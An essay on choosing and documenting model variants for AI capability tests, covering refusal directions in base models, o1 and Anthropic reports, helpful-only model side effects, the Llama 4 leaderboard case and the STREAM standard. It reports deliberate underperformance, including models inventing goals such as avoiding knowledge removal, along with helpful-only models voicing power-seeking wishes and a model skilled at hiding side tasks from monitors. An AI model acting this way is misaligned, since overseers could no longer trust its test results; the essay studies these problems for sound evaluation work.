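The three base models were Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the first LLaMA (7 billion). The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so they may have missed refusals worded differently. They also formatted each request as a dialogue, with a label or marker where the assistant's reply should begin. Some refusals are unsurprising in that format, because an assistant in a written dialogue might well turn down a harmful request.

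The researchers compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to see whether chat training had created a new refusal mechanism. The average difference gave them a "refusal direction" that they could add to the activity or remove from it. Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it almost stopped the Qwen and Gemma base models from refusing, and this worked even when the direction came from the chat version. In these two families, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

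That mechanism most likely comes from the pretraining data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, so their data may include its refusals. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen2, the next Qwen generation, included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. Olmo 3's midtraining data also contain instructions, so other recent base models could acquire the mechanism in the same way.

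Text from ChatGPT in the training data cannot fully explain why base models refuse requests. The first LLaMA refused about half of the requests, even though its web data predate ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations, and removing the refusal direction did not stop them. The model was also less capable, and some of its apparent refusals were claims that it did not understand the request.

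The prompt greatly affected how often the model refused. In a follow-up test reported under the post, Pythia 12B, an older base model with public training data, refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers. When the tester added an opening line describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these replies were also claims of incompetence. Adding such a line to help a base model follow instructions may therefore also add refusals, which testers should count as carefully as they would for a chat model.

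## Which variant to use in tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Developers often use helpful-only models for these tests, but these are imperfect substitutes for the deployed model because their training can change much more than how often they refuse.

### What a refusal leaves unknown

If a deployed model refuses every request a tester makes for help with a biological weapon, the tester learns that the safeguards held against those requests, but not whether the model could have given useful help. This ability would matter if someone got past the safeguards or stole the weights, or if the developer relaxed the safeguards for some customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

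Developers also need to test the deployed model to learn what users can get from the product. If a model cannot do a harmful task even without safeguards, how well the safeguards block that task hardly matters. If it can, the case for release depends on how well they work, and the developer has to test them by attacking the deployed configuration.

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test of December 2026 measured the models' hacking ability without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every run they completed. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of hacking ability under those conditions, but it does not show that a customer could do the same with the product when its safeguards are on.

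A low score from a model tested without safeguards is only good evidence that the model is not dangerous if the test is clearly easier than the real harmful task and the model clearly fails it. A model that fails a very hard test might still be able to help with an easier but harmful task.

### Snapshots and helpful-only versions at Anthropic

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. It wanted to see how abilities relevant to catastrophic risks developed during training. Early tests can give a developer time to prepare safeguards, but only a test of the release candidate covers everything the model has learned by the end of training.

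When several variants take the same test, a cautious developer will use the highest score, since a refusal or an unsuitable prompt may have lowered the others. But the highest score is also partly luck. If four equally able variants each get about half of 100 questions right, each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the four will be about 5 points too high on average. The actual excess is probably smaller, because variants of one model tend to miss the same questions. Overestimating a dangerous capability is tolerable in a safety test, but the same error would mislead someone measuring progress between models.

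In its September 2026 report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic takes its results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. It tests Mythos to learn the model's underlying ability and Fable to learn what the general public will experience. Anthropic seems to have continued this practice with the 5.2 models in November. The 5.1 report describes the variants in its opening section, and the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful differences from earlier reports in the opening section of the 5.2 report.

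Anthropic's test on influence campaigns shows why it is useful to test a helpful-only model. The test measures how well a model can plan and run a covert influence operation in a simulation. The fully trained Opus 5 refused, so its result didn't show how capable it was. The helpful-only version took part, and Anthropic found it well below the level needed to run an operation on its own.

The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored higher, in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer seemed hard enough to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. According to Anthropic, a helpful-only Opus 5.5 then scored above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1. The test would not have shown these differences if all three models had refused, as the fully trained Opus 5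 did.

The term "helpful-only" may mean different things in different reports. The report on Mythos 5.1 defines a helpful-only version as one without any safeguards, while the report on Opus 5.5 describes one with "reduced safety training". If some safety training remained in Opus 5.5, the resulting caution could explain part of the gap between the two models.

Switching off only the filters leaves the trained refusals in place. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 this way on coding and computer-use tasks, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. These tests measure how willing the model is to help, so they don't show how well it could do the tasks it refuses.

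A model can also score low for other reasons after its refusals are removed. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Participants also reported significant operational problems, some caused by the product and its tools. Such problems can hide a model's ability, as refusals can. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but was not convinced that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

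### The o1 report

Many of the difficulties with choosing a variant appeared in the report OpenAI (2024) published with o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI tested versions from before and after the additional safety training it required for launch, which it called "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". It used the pre-mitigation versions only for research. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the post-mitigation risk was "medium" or lower.

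The table gives results for tests where OpenAI described both versions. The first row covers o1-preview, an earlier release in the same series, and the others cover o1.

| Test | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding a virus's genetic sequence online (o1-preview) | 0% | 100% |
| The same task (o1) | 83% | 83% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols, points above GPT-4o | 6 | 8 |
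| Persuading GPT-4o to make a payment | 24% | 27% |
| Share of the available money obtained | 5% | 4% |
| Political messages preferred to GPT-4o's | 47.1% | refused |

In two of the biology tests, the version with safeguards scored higher. The protocol test, an open-ended form of ProtocolQA, has 108 questions, so o1's difference of 2 points is about two questions and could easily be chance. The difference on the sequence task is too large to dismiss as chance, even though OpenAI allowed only about ten attempts.

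Safety training is unlikely to have taught o1-preview to look up a sequence. OpenAI says that its pre-mitigation models had different post-training from the released ones, and a difference in how well the two versions used tools or followed instructions could explain the result. The pre-mitigation model therefore differed from the released model in more than its refusals. On this task, a tester who used only the pre-mitigation model would have concluded that o1-preview lacked an ability that the public version had.

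Other tests gave the result the method predicts. Biology experts compared the models' long answers on biological threats with answers from human experts, and judged the pre-mitigation o1's answers more accurate in 75% of comparisons and easier to carry out in 80%. OpenAI gave no overall figures for the post-mitigation models because those models consistently refused questions on certain stages of the process. In tests on nuclear and radiological weapons, experts rated 10 of 42 conversations with a pre-mitigation model as medium risk, and the post-mitigation o1 refused all the prompts that had produced a medium or high rating.

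OpenAI's safety advisers rated the pre-mitigation o1 as medium risk overall and low risk in cybersecurity. But the cybersecurity scores that OpenAI described came from the post-mitigation version, which solved 13% of professional-level hacking challenges in up to 12 attempts each. If safety training lowered that score, the pre-mitigation model's cybersecurity rating partly reflected the effect of the safeguards. The advisers were cautious in rating the post-mitigation model, giving it the same risk ratings as the pre-mitigation one.

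The report also drew criticism for testing the wrong snapshot. o1 solved 13% of university-level hacking challenges, while the older o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, and described the o1 it had tested as "near-final". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon then explained that the company had run these tests on an earlier snapshot, and that the released o1 followed instructions better.

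In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), Mowshowitz argued that this defeated the purpose of the system card. Its tests were supposed to establish whether o1 was safe to release, but many of them were run on a weaker model. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released version and got no substantive reply. The system card partly disclosed the problem by calling the tested model "near-final", but readers could not tell from this how far off the scores might be.

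OpenAI's September 2024 report on o1-preview gives an idea of how much scores can differ between variants. On the multiple-choice form of ProtocolQA, a near-final snapshot scored 74.5% and the final model 81%. Human experts with internet access had scored about 79% in the benchmark developers' own tests. The near-final score alone would therefore have placed the model below the experts, although the released model scored slightly above them.

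Better elicitation can change a result even more than testing a later snapshot. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also had an earlier snapshot of o1. With METR's basic software for running a model as an agent, o1 seemed weaker than a model that was already public. After METR adapted the software, partly by having it choose among six options at each step, o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were still spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. OpenAI called its risk tests a lower bound on what o1 might do. Mowshowitz objected that deciding whether to release a model requires an upper bound.

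At least some reports have since become clearer about what they test. Anthropic's results come from the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise, a rule that would have prevented much of the confusion over o1. Anthropic also states which configuration it evaluates in each section of its reports.

### Side effects of helpful-only training

A helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with all requests, could be a flawed test instrument. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in 7% of cases on the study's measure, before the researchers had trained it on anything else. The training to comply seems to have caused emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations.

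Further training on harmless human data, or on examples of a model gaming its tests, raised the misalignment rate to as much as three times its original level. The researchers did not know whether this would happen with other models. Testers sometimes fine-tune a helpful-only model on a task to elicit its full ability, and this may make the model behave worse even if the training data are harmless.

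In 2026, researchers working through MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which support research on AI safety, studied these side effects in more detail. They tested five models that others had trained or altered to comply with harmful requests. All the Claude models in the table are helpful-only versions.

| Model | Problems the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Jinx 32B, made from Qwen3 32B | often seriously misaligned; disowned its harmful answers when questioned; endorsed users' delusions |
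| An altered Qwen3.5 35B | sometimes misaligned; endorsed users' delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | occasionally misaligned; endorsed users' delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | often refused harmful requests; disowned its harmful answers when questioned |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | refused some harmful requests; endorsed users' delusions; underperformed on purpose |

The misalignment varied greatly in severity. Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users and said it wanted world domination. Sonnet 4 showed problems much more rarely, usually by saying it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. That preference is a natural extension of training a model not to refuse, but it would be dangerous in a very capable model.

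The refusals that remain in a helpful-only model matter most when measuring ability. Testers have to count refusals on this variant too, rather than assume from its name that there are none.

A model that answers every question may still not reveal what it knows. The researchers asked about topics that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, and counted a reply as censored if the model either refused or adopted the government's framing. The original Qwen3.5 gave censored replies 93.5% of the time, refusing in 21% of cases and adopting the framing in 72.5%. The altered version never refused, but it adopted the framing in 96.5% of its replies. A tester who counted only refusals would have seen them fall to zero and might have missed the rise in slanted answers.

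Most of the helpful-only models also helped with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, though they followed other system prompts. Evaluators therefore cannot use them to predict how well a safety instruction would work in the deployed product.

### What character training repaired

Developers have not published how they made most of these models, so the researchers trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Training that simply rewarded compliance with harmful requests produced many of the same problems, and misalignment generally grew as training went on. Training on the same amount of harmless data did not cause serious misalignment, so the harmful examples were probably responsible, rather than fine-tuning itself.

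Starting from a base model did not avoid the problem. Some base models still often refused harmful requests after being trained to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics, which fits the earlier evidence that base models can refuse. Training base models to comply with harmful requests often caused more misalignment than the same training did in models that already had safety training.

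The researchers then added character training. They wrote a constitution describing how a consistent helpful-only model should behave, and trained the models on questions about it. They also trained some versions on documents based on the constitution. This reduced misalignment and made the models less likely to disown their harmful answers. The models also became better at obeying a system prompt that told them to refuse, and the Qwen versions gave fewer censored replies. Without such a prompt, the models still complied with harmful requests, which is what makes helpful-only models useful for testing.

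To check whether the training had only hidden the misalignment until something triggered it, the researchers had the models answer harmful requests and then asked them questions about seeking power. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on the documents, but stayed far below the level of other helpful-only models. Informal searches for other triggers found none that worked consistently. This is encouraging, though such a search can easily miss a rare trigger.

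The models still often endorsed users' delusions, despite training meant to prevent it, and they showed more misalignment when they answered without reasoning first. They were also less warm than ordinary models. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, many answered the question without acknowledging the loss. These models are therefore unsuitable for measuring how the deployed model treats people in distress.

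### Deliberate underperformance

A model could make a capability test inaccurate without refusing anything by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Researchers tested for this by giving models simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in the system prompt. When given such a goal, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5. In its written reasoning, the helpful-only model put the goal ahead of giving correct answers.

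The comparison does not show that helpful-only training made Opus 4.5 more deceptive. The ordinary version often recognised the setup as a test and rejected it, so it might have underperformed more if the situation had seemed real. Most of the other helpful-only models underperformed no more than their ordinary counterparts. Tests for dangerous capabilities also usually do not give the model a reason to fail, so the effect on real scores may be small.

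However, the models trained on constitution documents occasionally underperformed even when the researchers had given them no goal. In their reasoning, they referred to goals they had made up, such as being deployed or avoiding the removal of knowledge. A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities could affect whether a model is deployed or has knowledge removed. The character training that repaired the models' other faults may therefore have made their scores on such tests less trustworthy.

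Anthropic looked for this problem in its tests of Opus 4.6. According to its report, quoted in Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from dangerous-capability tests of the final snapshot, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort, or signs that the tested model had considered them.

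A sample of that size would almost certainly catch a common problem. If 1% of all transcripts contained recognisable underperformance, the chance of drawing none would be about 1 in 23,000. But the problem might affect only one of the four snapshots. If each snapshot contributed 250 transcripts and 1% of the helpful-only transcripts were affected, the sample would miss them all about 8% of the time. It is therefore better to report results separately for each variant.

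The check also depends on the grader recognising underperformance. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would underperform without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz doubted that testers could count on such mentions in future. Later evidence partly supports his concern, since Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the model in internal use.

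### Estimating the deployed model's ability

A helpful-only model's score estimates what the deployed model could do without its safeguards. This estimate can be too low if the helpful-only version comes from an earlier snapshot, still refuses some requests, or lost some ability in training. It can be too high if that version received extra training on tasks similar to those in the test.

Testing both variants on harmless material can reveal some of these differences. Let $D$ be a score on a hazardous test and $H$ a score on a harmless test of similar skills, with the subscript $h$ for the helpful-only model and $d$ for the deployed one. The number of points that safeguards remove from the deployed model's hazardous score is then roughly

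$$(D_h-D_d)-(H_h-H_d).$$

Here is an invented example.

| Variant | Harmless biology | Hazardous biology |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpful-only | 70% | 60% |
| Deployed | 75% | 35% |

The helpful-only model scores 25 points higher than the deployed model on hazardous biology but 5 points lower on harmless biology. If it is also 5 points less capable on the hazardous material, the safeguards lower the deployed model's score by about 30 points. Without them, the deployed model could score about 65%, so the helpful-only score of 60% would underestimate its capability.

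This correction works only if the harmless test does not trigger the safeguards and the general difference between the variants is about the same in both subjects. It cannot detect a model that underperforms only on hazardous questions, so the tester should also read a sample of each variant's failures and try again with different prompts or tools where the model seems capable of doing better.

A helpful-only model is a much weaker guide to behaviour. Its misalignment, agreement with delusions or lack of warmth may come from the training that removed its refusals. A tester who wants to know whether the released product deceives users or obeys safety instructions needs to test the release candidate.

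### Open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can run it behind filters and block customers who misuse it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without filters or train it further. Refusals in the released version therefore reveal little about the worst someone could do with it. Even tests of a helpful-only version may understate the risk, because further training can improve a model's skills in a dangerous field as well as make it more compliant.

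Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared these with other models on its tests for severe risks. The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "high" capability level in both fields. In biology, they may have been slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI treated these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

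The comparison with other open-weight models is disputable. Releasing a model adds little to what a malicious person can do if an equally capable one is already available. But if every developer compares its model only with the most recent release, a series of small increases could add up to a large one that nobody has judged acceptable. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "high" level, avoids this problem as long as the tests can detect when a model reaches it.

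An estimate of the worst case also depends on how much effort the tester puts in. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most people who might misuse gpt-oss, so its tests may overstate what those people could have achieved in 2025. However, the weights remain available as training methods improve and computing power becomes cheaper. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model that turns out to be more capable than expected, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Before releasing weights, it therefore needs to leave a larger margin between the highest score it can produce and the level it considers too dangerous.

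## How to report which variant was tested

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a leaderboard score from a different variant than the one people could download. A short entry beside each score can prevent this kind of confusion. It should list the snapshot, its training and safeguards, how the tester counted refusals, and whether the tested model matches the released one.

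### The Llama 4 leaderboard score

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of models A and B, the expected share of votes for A, leaving out ties, is

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

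A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of the votes.

Meta released Maverick's weights on April 5. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a rating of 1417 and credited it to "an experimental chat version". That rating put Maverick in second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers soon noticed the model did much worse on other platforms.

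LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, including the prompts and replies. The experimental version of Meta's model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, this version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

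The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models' ratings were only marginally apart, according to The Decoder. But anyone who chose Maverick for its second place would have downloaded a different variant from the one that ranked second.

Meta had disclosed part of this. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But readers had no warning that the result did not apply to the free model. A precise name is of little use to readers who don't know how that variant relates to the product.

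The problem may have extended beyond one leaderboard. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, scores published under one name came from several variants, much as OpenAI's GPT-4 exam results combined different snapshots.

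### Choosing the best of many variants

Maverick's experimental version was one of many that Meta tried. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Developers could see the results and did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

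As in tests for dangerous capabilities, the highest of several scores is partly luck. If the variants are equally good and each rating has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $N$ ratings will be too high by an average of

$$\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_N)],$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected excess is about $0.56\sigma$ for two variants, $1.5\sigma$ for 10, $2.0\sigma$ for 27 and $2.2\sigma$ for 50.

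To see the effect in practice, Singh and colleagues entered the same small image model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The entries were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The team also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

If the published margins are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap between the identical models is only about 1.1 standard errors, which is unsurprising. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

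LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The company pointed out that the ratings of the identical models had overlapping intervals. It also wrote that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could submit several variants, subject to capacity. Most of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena has an interest in defending its ratings.

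The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in its summary of simulation results, but about 50 points from testing 20 in its main text. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of ratings arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

In the formula above, the gain depends heavily on the spread, $\sigma$. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a $\sigma$ of about 65, and 50 points from 20 requires about 27. LMArena's 11 points from 50 variants requires only about 5, which voting error alone could plausibly produce after several thousand votes. The larger values make sense only if voters also like some variants more than others. One pair of Aya models is too little evidence to show how large such differences usually are.

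LMArena approves of developers using the site to find their best model. Fresh votes after release remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but they do not show whether the winning variant is better in general or only better suited to LMArena's voters. The software developer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's initial reply for skipping over the practice of choosing the best variant and leaving the other scores unpublished. He argued that the practice encourages developers to game the ranking and hides how well they are really doing.

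Testing private variants also lets a developer collect more data. Singh and colleagues found that running three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not establish the same gain with human voters. The result still suggests that a developer can prepare a variant for this style of test, as others have done for multiple-choice exams.

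The rules have since become stricter. Under a May 2025 policy, if a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena (2025) marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allow some models onto the leaderboard up to two weeks before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

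That rule would cover a repeat of the Llama 4 case if the developer used this early-release route. The rule still depends largely on the developer's word, because outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's weights. Arena also lets developers choose a system prompt for the test, so customers may get a different configuration even if the weights are identical.

### What the STREAM standard requires

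A wrong leaderboard rank may lead someone to choose a worse chatbot, but testing the wrong variant for help with biological weapons could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Such tests are a key part of the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice and many companies' safety policies, but in 2025 there was no widely used standard for documenting them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed one for chemical and biological benchmarks, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

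Three of STREAM's 28 criteria deal with the tested model and how the testers ran it. For each criterion, a grader gives a report one point for meeting it in full, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise.

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | List the versions tested, label any that are identical to the deployed model, and state whether each had full, reduced or minimal safeguards | If no test used the deployed model, estimate how its capability differs from that of the tested versions |
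| Safeguards | Name those active in each test and state whether testers tried to get around them | Describe how thorough the attempts were, or explain why there were none |
| Elicitation | List the methods used, including prompts, sampling and tools | Give details such as example prompts, temperature and token limits |

A developer that tests the deployed model earns the full point by meeting the minimum requirement for reporting the model version. If it tests a different version, its report also needs an estimate of how far the tested snapshot was from the released one to earn full credit. A label such as "near-final", which OpenAI used for the o1 model it tested, would not be enough on its own.

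McCaslin and colleagues don't prescribe a method for estimating the difference in capability between the two models. A developer can run both on a benchmark that is hard enough to separate them, or describe the training that the tested version missed. Even a brief qualitative judgement is acceptable. This takes little effort, but a phrase like "slightly less capable" gives the reader little information. A measured difference on a harmless test of similar skills is much more useful.

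STREAM's rule on refusals is less strict. If refusals affected a test, the report should disclose how much, for example by giving the number of questions refused. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that graders will often be unable to tell when a report has ignored a rule that applies only in some cases, like this one, so a report that breaks it may not lose any points. Readers also need to know how refusals were scored. Another STREAM criterion covers unusual details of scoring, but it would be simpler to require the number of refusals and the scoring rule together.

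A developer gets credit for this information only if it appears in the model report itself. Full marks show only that readers have enough information to judge the tests, so a report could get them even if a test is badly designed or the model is dangerous.

McCaslin and colleagues tried STREAM's scoring system on several published reports to check that the wording was clear, but their example of a graded report is invented, so STREAM does not establish how well real reports score.

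### How much developers currently report

The best figures on current reporting practice come from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a broader project that collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its system combines information about the model, the benchmark and the test run, and shows readers which information is missing.

In a check of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimal settings needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the limit on output length from 95.6%. Every record of an agent test lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

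Developers recorded fewer of their evaluation settings than independent testers did. In 180 cases where both had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures cover only what was recorded in the database. A setting that a developer published only in a long PDF may be missing, so the true disclosure rate could be higher. But a reader who sees the score on a leaderboard doesn't see that setting either.

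Missing settings make conflicting results hard to explain. Only 1.8% of the model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Several organisations had used the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 51.9% of those groups, scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of these conflicts could come from differences in the variant, prompt or grader, or from chance.

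*Evaluation Cards* does not require anyone to name the variant. Reuel and colleagues let every field stay empty and assign no grades. The wider framework has a heading for mitigations and adaptations, but the minimal set of settings covers neither the training stage nor the safeguards, so the 96.5% figure does not measure how often reports fail to identify the variant. A record could include every minimal setting and still not show whether the score came from a base model or the public product.

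Reuel and colleagues combine results listed under different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The name with a date identifies a particular snapshot, while the others could refer to several. A database that merges them should keep the original label beside each score, or readers may mistake a change between snapshots for a disagreement between testers.

### An example entry

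The table below is an example entry for an invented system, Heron 3. The test has 200 questions about solving problems in a biology laboratory, and the developer ran it on both the released model and a helpful-only variant.

| Item | Released model | Helpful-only variant |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | heron-3-1020, saved October 20, 2026 | heron-3-ho-1006, saved October 6, 2026 |
| Training stage | Final, after instruction tuning, RLHF and RL with verifiable rewards | Built from the October 6 snapshot, then trained to comply with all requests |
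| Safeguards active | Trained refusals and a biology filter | No filter; a few trained refusals remain |
| Access and test date | Public developer API, November 2, 2026 | Internal server, November 2, 2026 |
| Prompt format | Chat template, public system prompt, no worked examples | Same |
| Attempts and limits | One per question, temperature 1, up to 16,000 tokens | Same |
| Grader | A language model with a fixed version number, which agreed with two biologists on 96 of 100 sample replies | Same |
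| Refusals and blocks | 18 refusals and 42 filter blocks, each worth zero | 3 refusals, each worth zero |
| Technical failures | None | None |
| Score on all questions | 104 of 200 (52%) | 146 of 200 (73%) |
| Score on answered questions | 104 of 140 (74%) | 146 of 197 (74%) |
| Relation to the released version | Identical to the version released on October 27 | Earlier snapshot; scored 78% on 300 harmless biology questions, against 81% for the released model |

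The released model's result alone shows only that the model would have scored between 52% and 82% without safeguards, depending on how many of the 60 missing answers it would have got right. The helpful-only variant's result suggests about 73%, or perhaps 76% if the 3-point difference on harmless questions carries over. That difference is nine questions out of 300, or roughly one standard error, so the correction is small and uncertain.

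The entry also gives customers the number they need, which is how often the product answers questions like these correctly (about half the time). Most of the missing answers come from the filter, which a developer might be able to adjust without retraining the model. A single score of 52% would not show the filter's effect.

The grader needs its own row because a change in the grading rule can look like a change in the model. In April 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice replies worded as "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that this raised Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model released alongside Maverick, from 36 to 43 on the company's overall index, while Maverick gained only one point.

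How the tester accessed the model also matters, particularly for open weights that many companies host. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed Llama 4's uneven quality in its first days on services that were still adjusting their setups. An entry that names the host and software would let another tester check that explanation.

A leaderboard has no room for the full table, but it can show a short label such as "heron-3-1020, released version, filters on, tested November 2, 2026; 60 missing answers scored as zero". The label should link to the complete entry. If the developer used the same test to select the variant from several candidates, the entry should also state how many candidates there were and what rule the developer used to choose.

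### Matching the variant to the question

An accurate entry cannot rescue a test on the wrong variant. The choice should follow from what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Variant to test | What the tester also needs |
|---|---|---|
| What did pretraining teach the model? | The base model | Worked examples, several prompt formats and a note of any instruction data in pretraining or midtraining |
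| What do users get? | The deployed model, with its usual system prompt and safeguards | A count of refusals, and a new test after each update |
| What could misuse achieve? | A helpful-only version of the final snapshot; for open weights, also a version trained to excel at the harmful task | Strong elicitation, plus separate attacks on the deployed model to test its safeguards |
| Did a training method help? | The snapshots immediately before and after that training | The same number of attempts, the same grader, repeated runs and a suitable prompt for each snapshot |

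A developer may not have kept the ideal snapshot, and an outsider may have access only to the product. Testers can then use the nearest available variant, as long as they narrow their conclusion to match. For example, a test of a deployed model can show that pretraining and later training together produced an ability, but not which of them was responsible.

Testers need to take the same care when comparing different companies' models, because a helpful-only score for one model and a filtered score for another do not show which is more capable. To answer a question about training, the tester should use the fair comparison described earlier.

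### Cost, secrecy and hazardous details

A long form may take less work than it seems, which matters because developers often write model reports under severe time pressure. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid requirements that would take much more work than a rigorous test already involves. When they wrote sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Most of the Heron entry consists of facts the testers needed to run the test.

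Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical of forms, arguing that filling them in by hand duplicates work and that developers have been slow to adopt this kind of documentation. They propose collecting the information automatically from existing sources. But automatic collection cannot recover facts the developer never published. A sensible compromise is for the developer to write the entry once, in a format that software can read, and let leaderboards copy it.

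Testing a second variant takes much more work than filling in a form, especially for long agent tasks, and STREAM does not require it for every test. A developer that has results only from an earlier snapshot can compare that snapshot with the released model on a smaller benchmark and publish the difference. Testing the release candidate is easier to justify if the earlier snapshot came close to a danger threshold.

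Secrecy is a weak reason to omit most of the entry. A snapshot's label and date don't reveal its weights or training data, and "after RLHF" reveals little about the method. Developers have better reasons to keep unreleased variants private, such as protecting the anonymity of a model still in development. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing can be legitimate, but they want every score published permanently and a limit on how many variants a developer can test at once, for example three.

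Publishing the number of variants tested would be a smaller step. Suppose a developer chose the best of 27 equally good variants, each with a rating error of 5 points. By the earlier formula, the winner's rating would be about 10 points too high on average. A reader who knew how many variants were tested could allow for this without seeing the unpublished scores. The correction accounts only for luck, so it would not reveal whether the developer had tuned the winner to the leaderboard.

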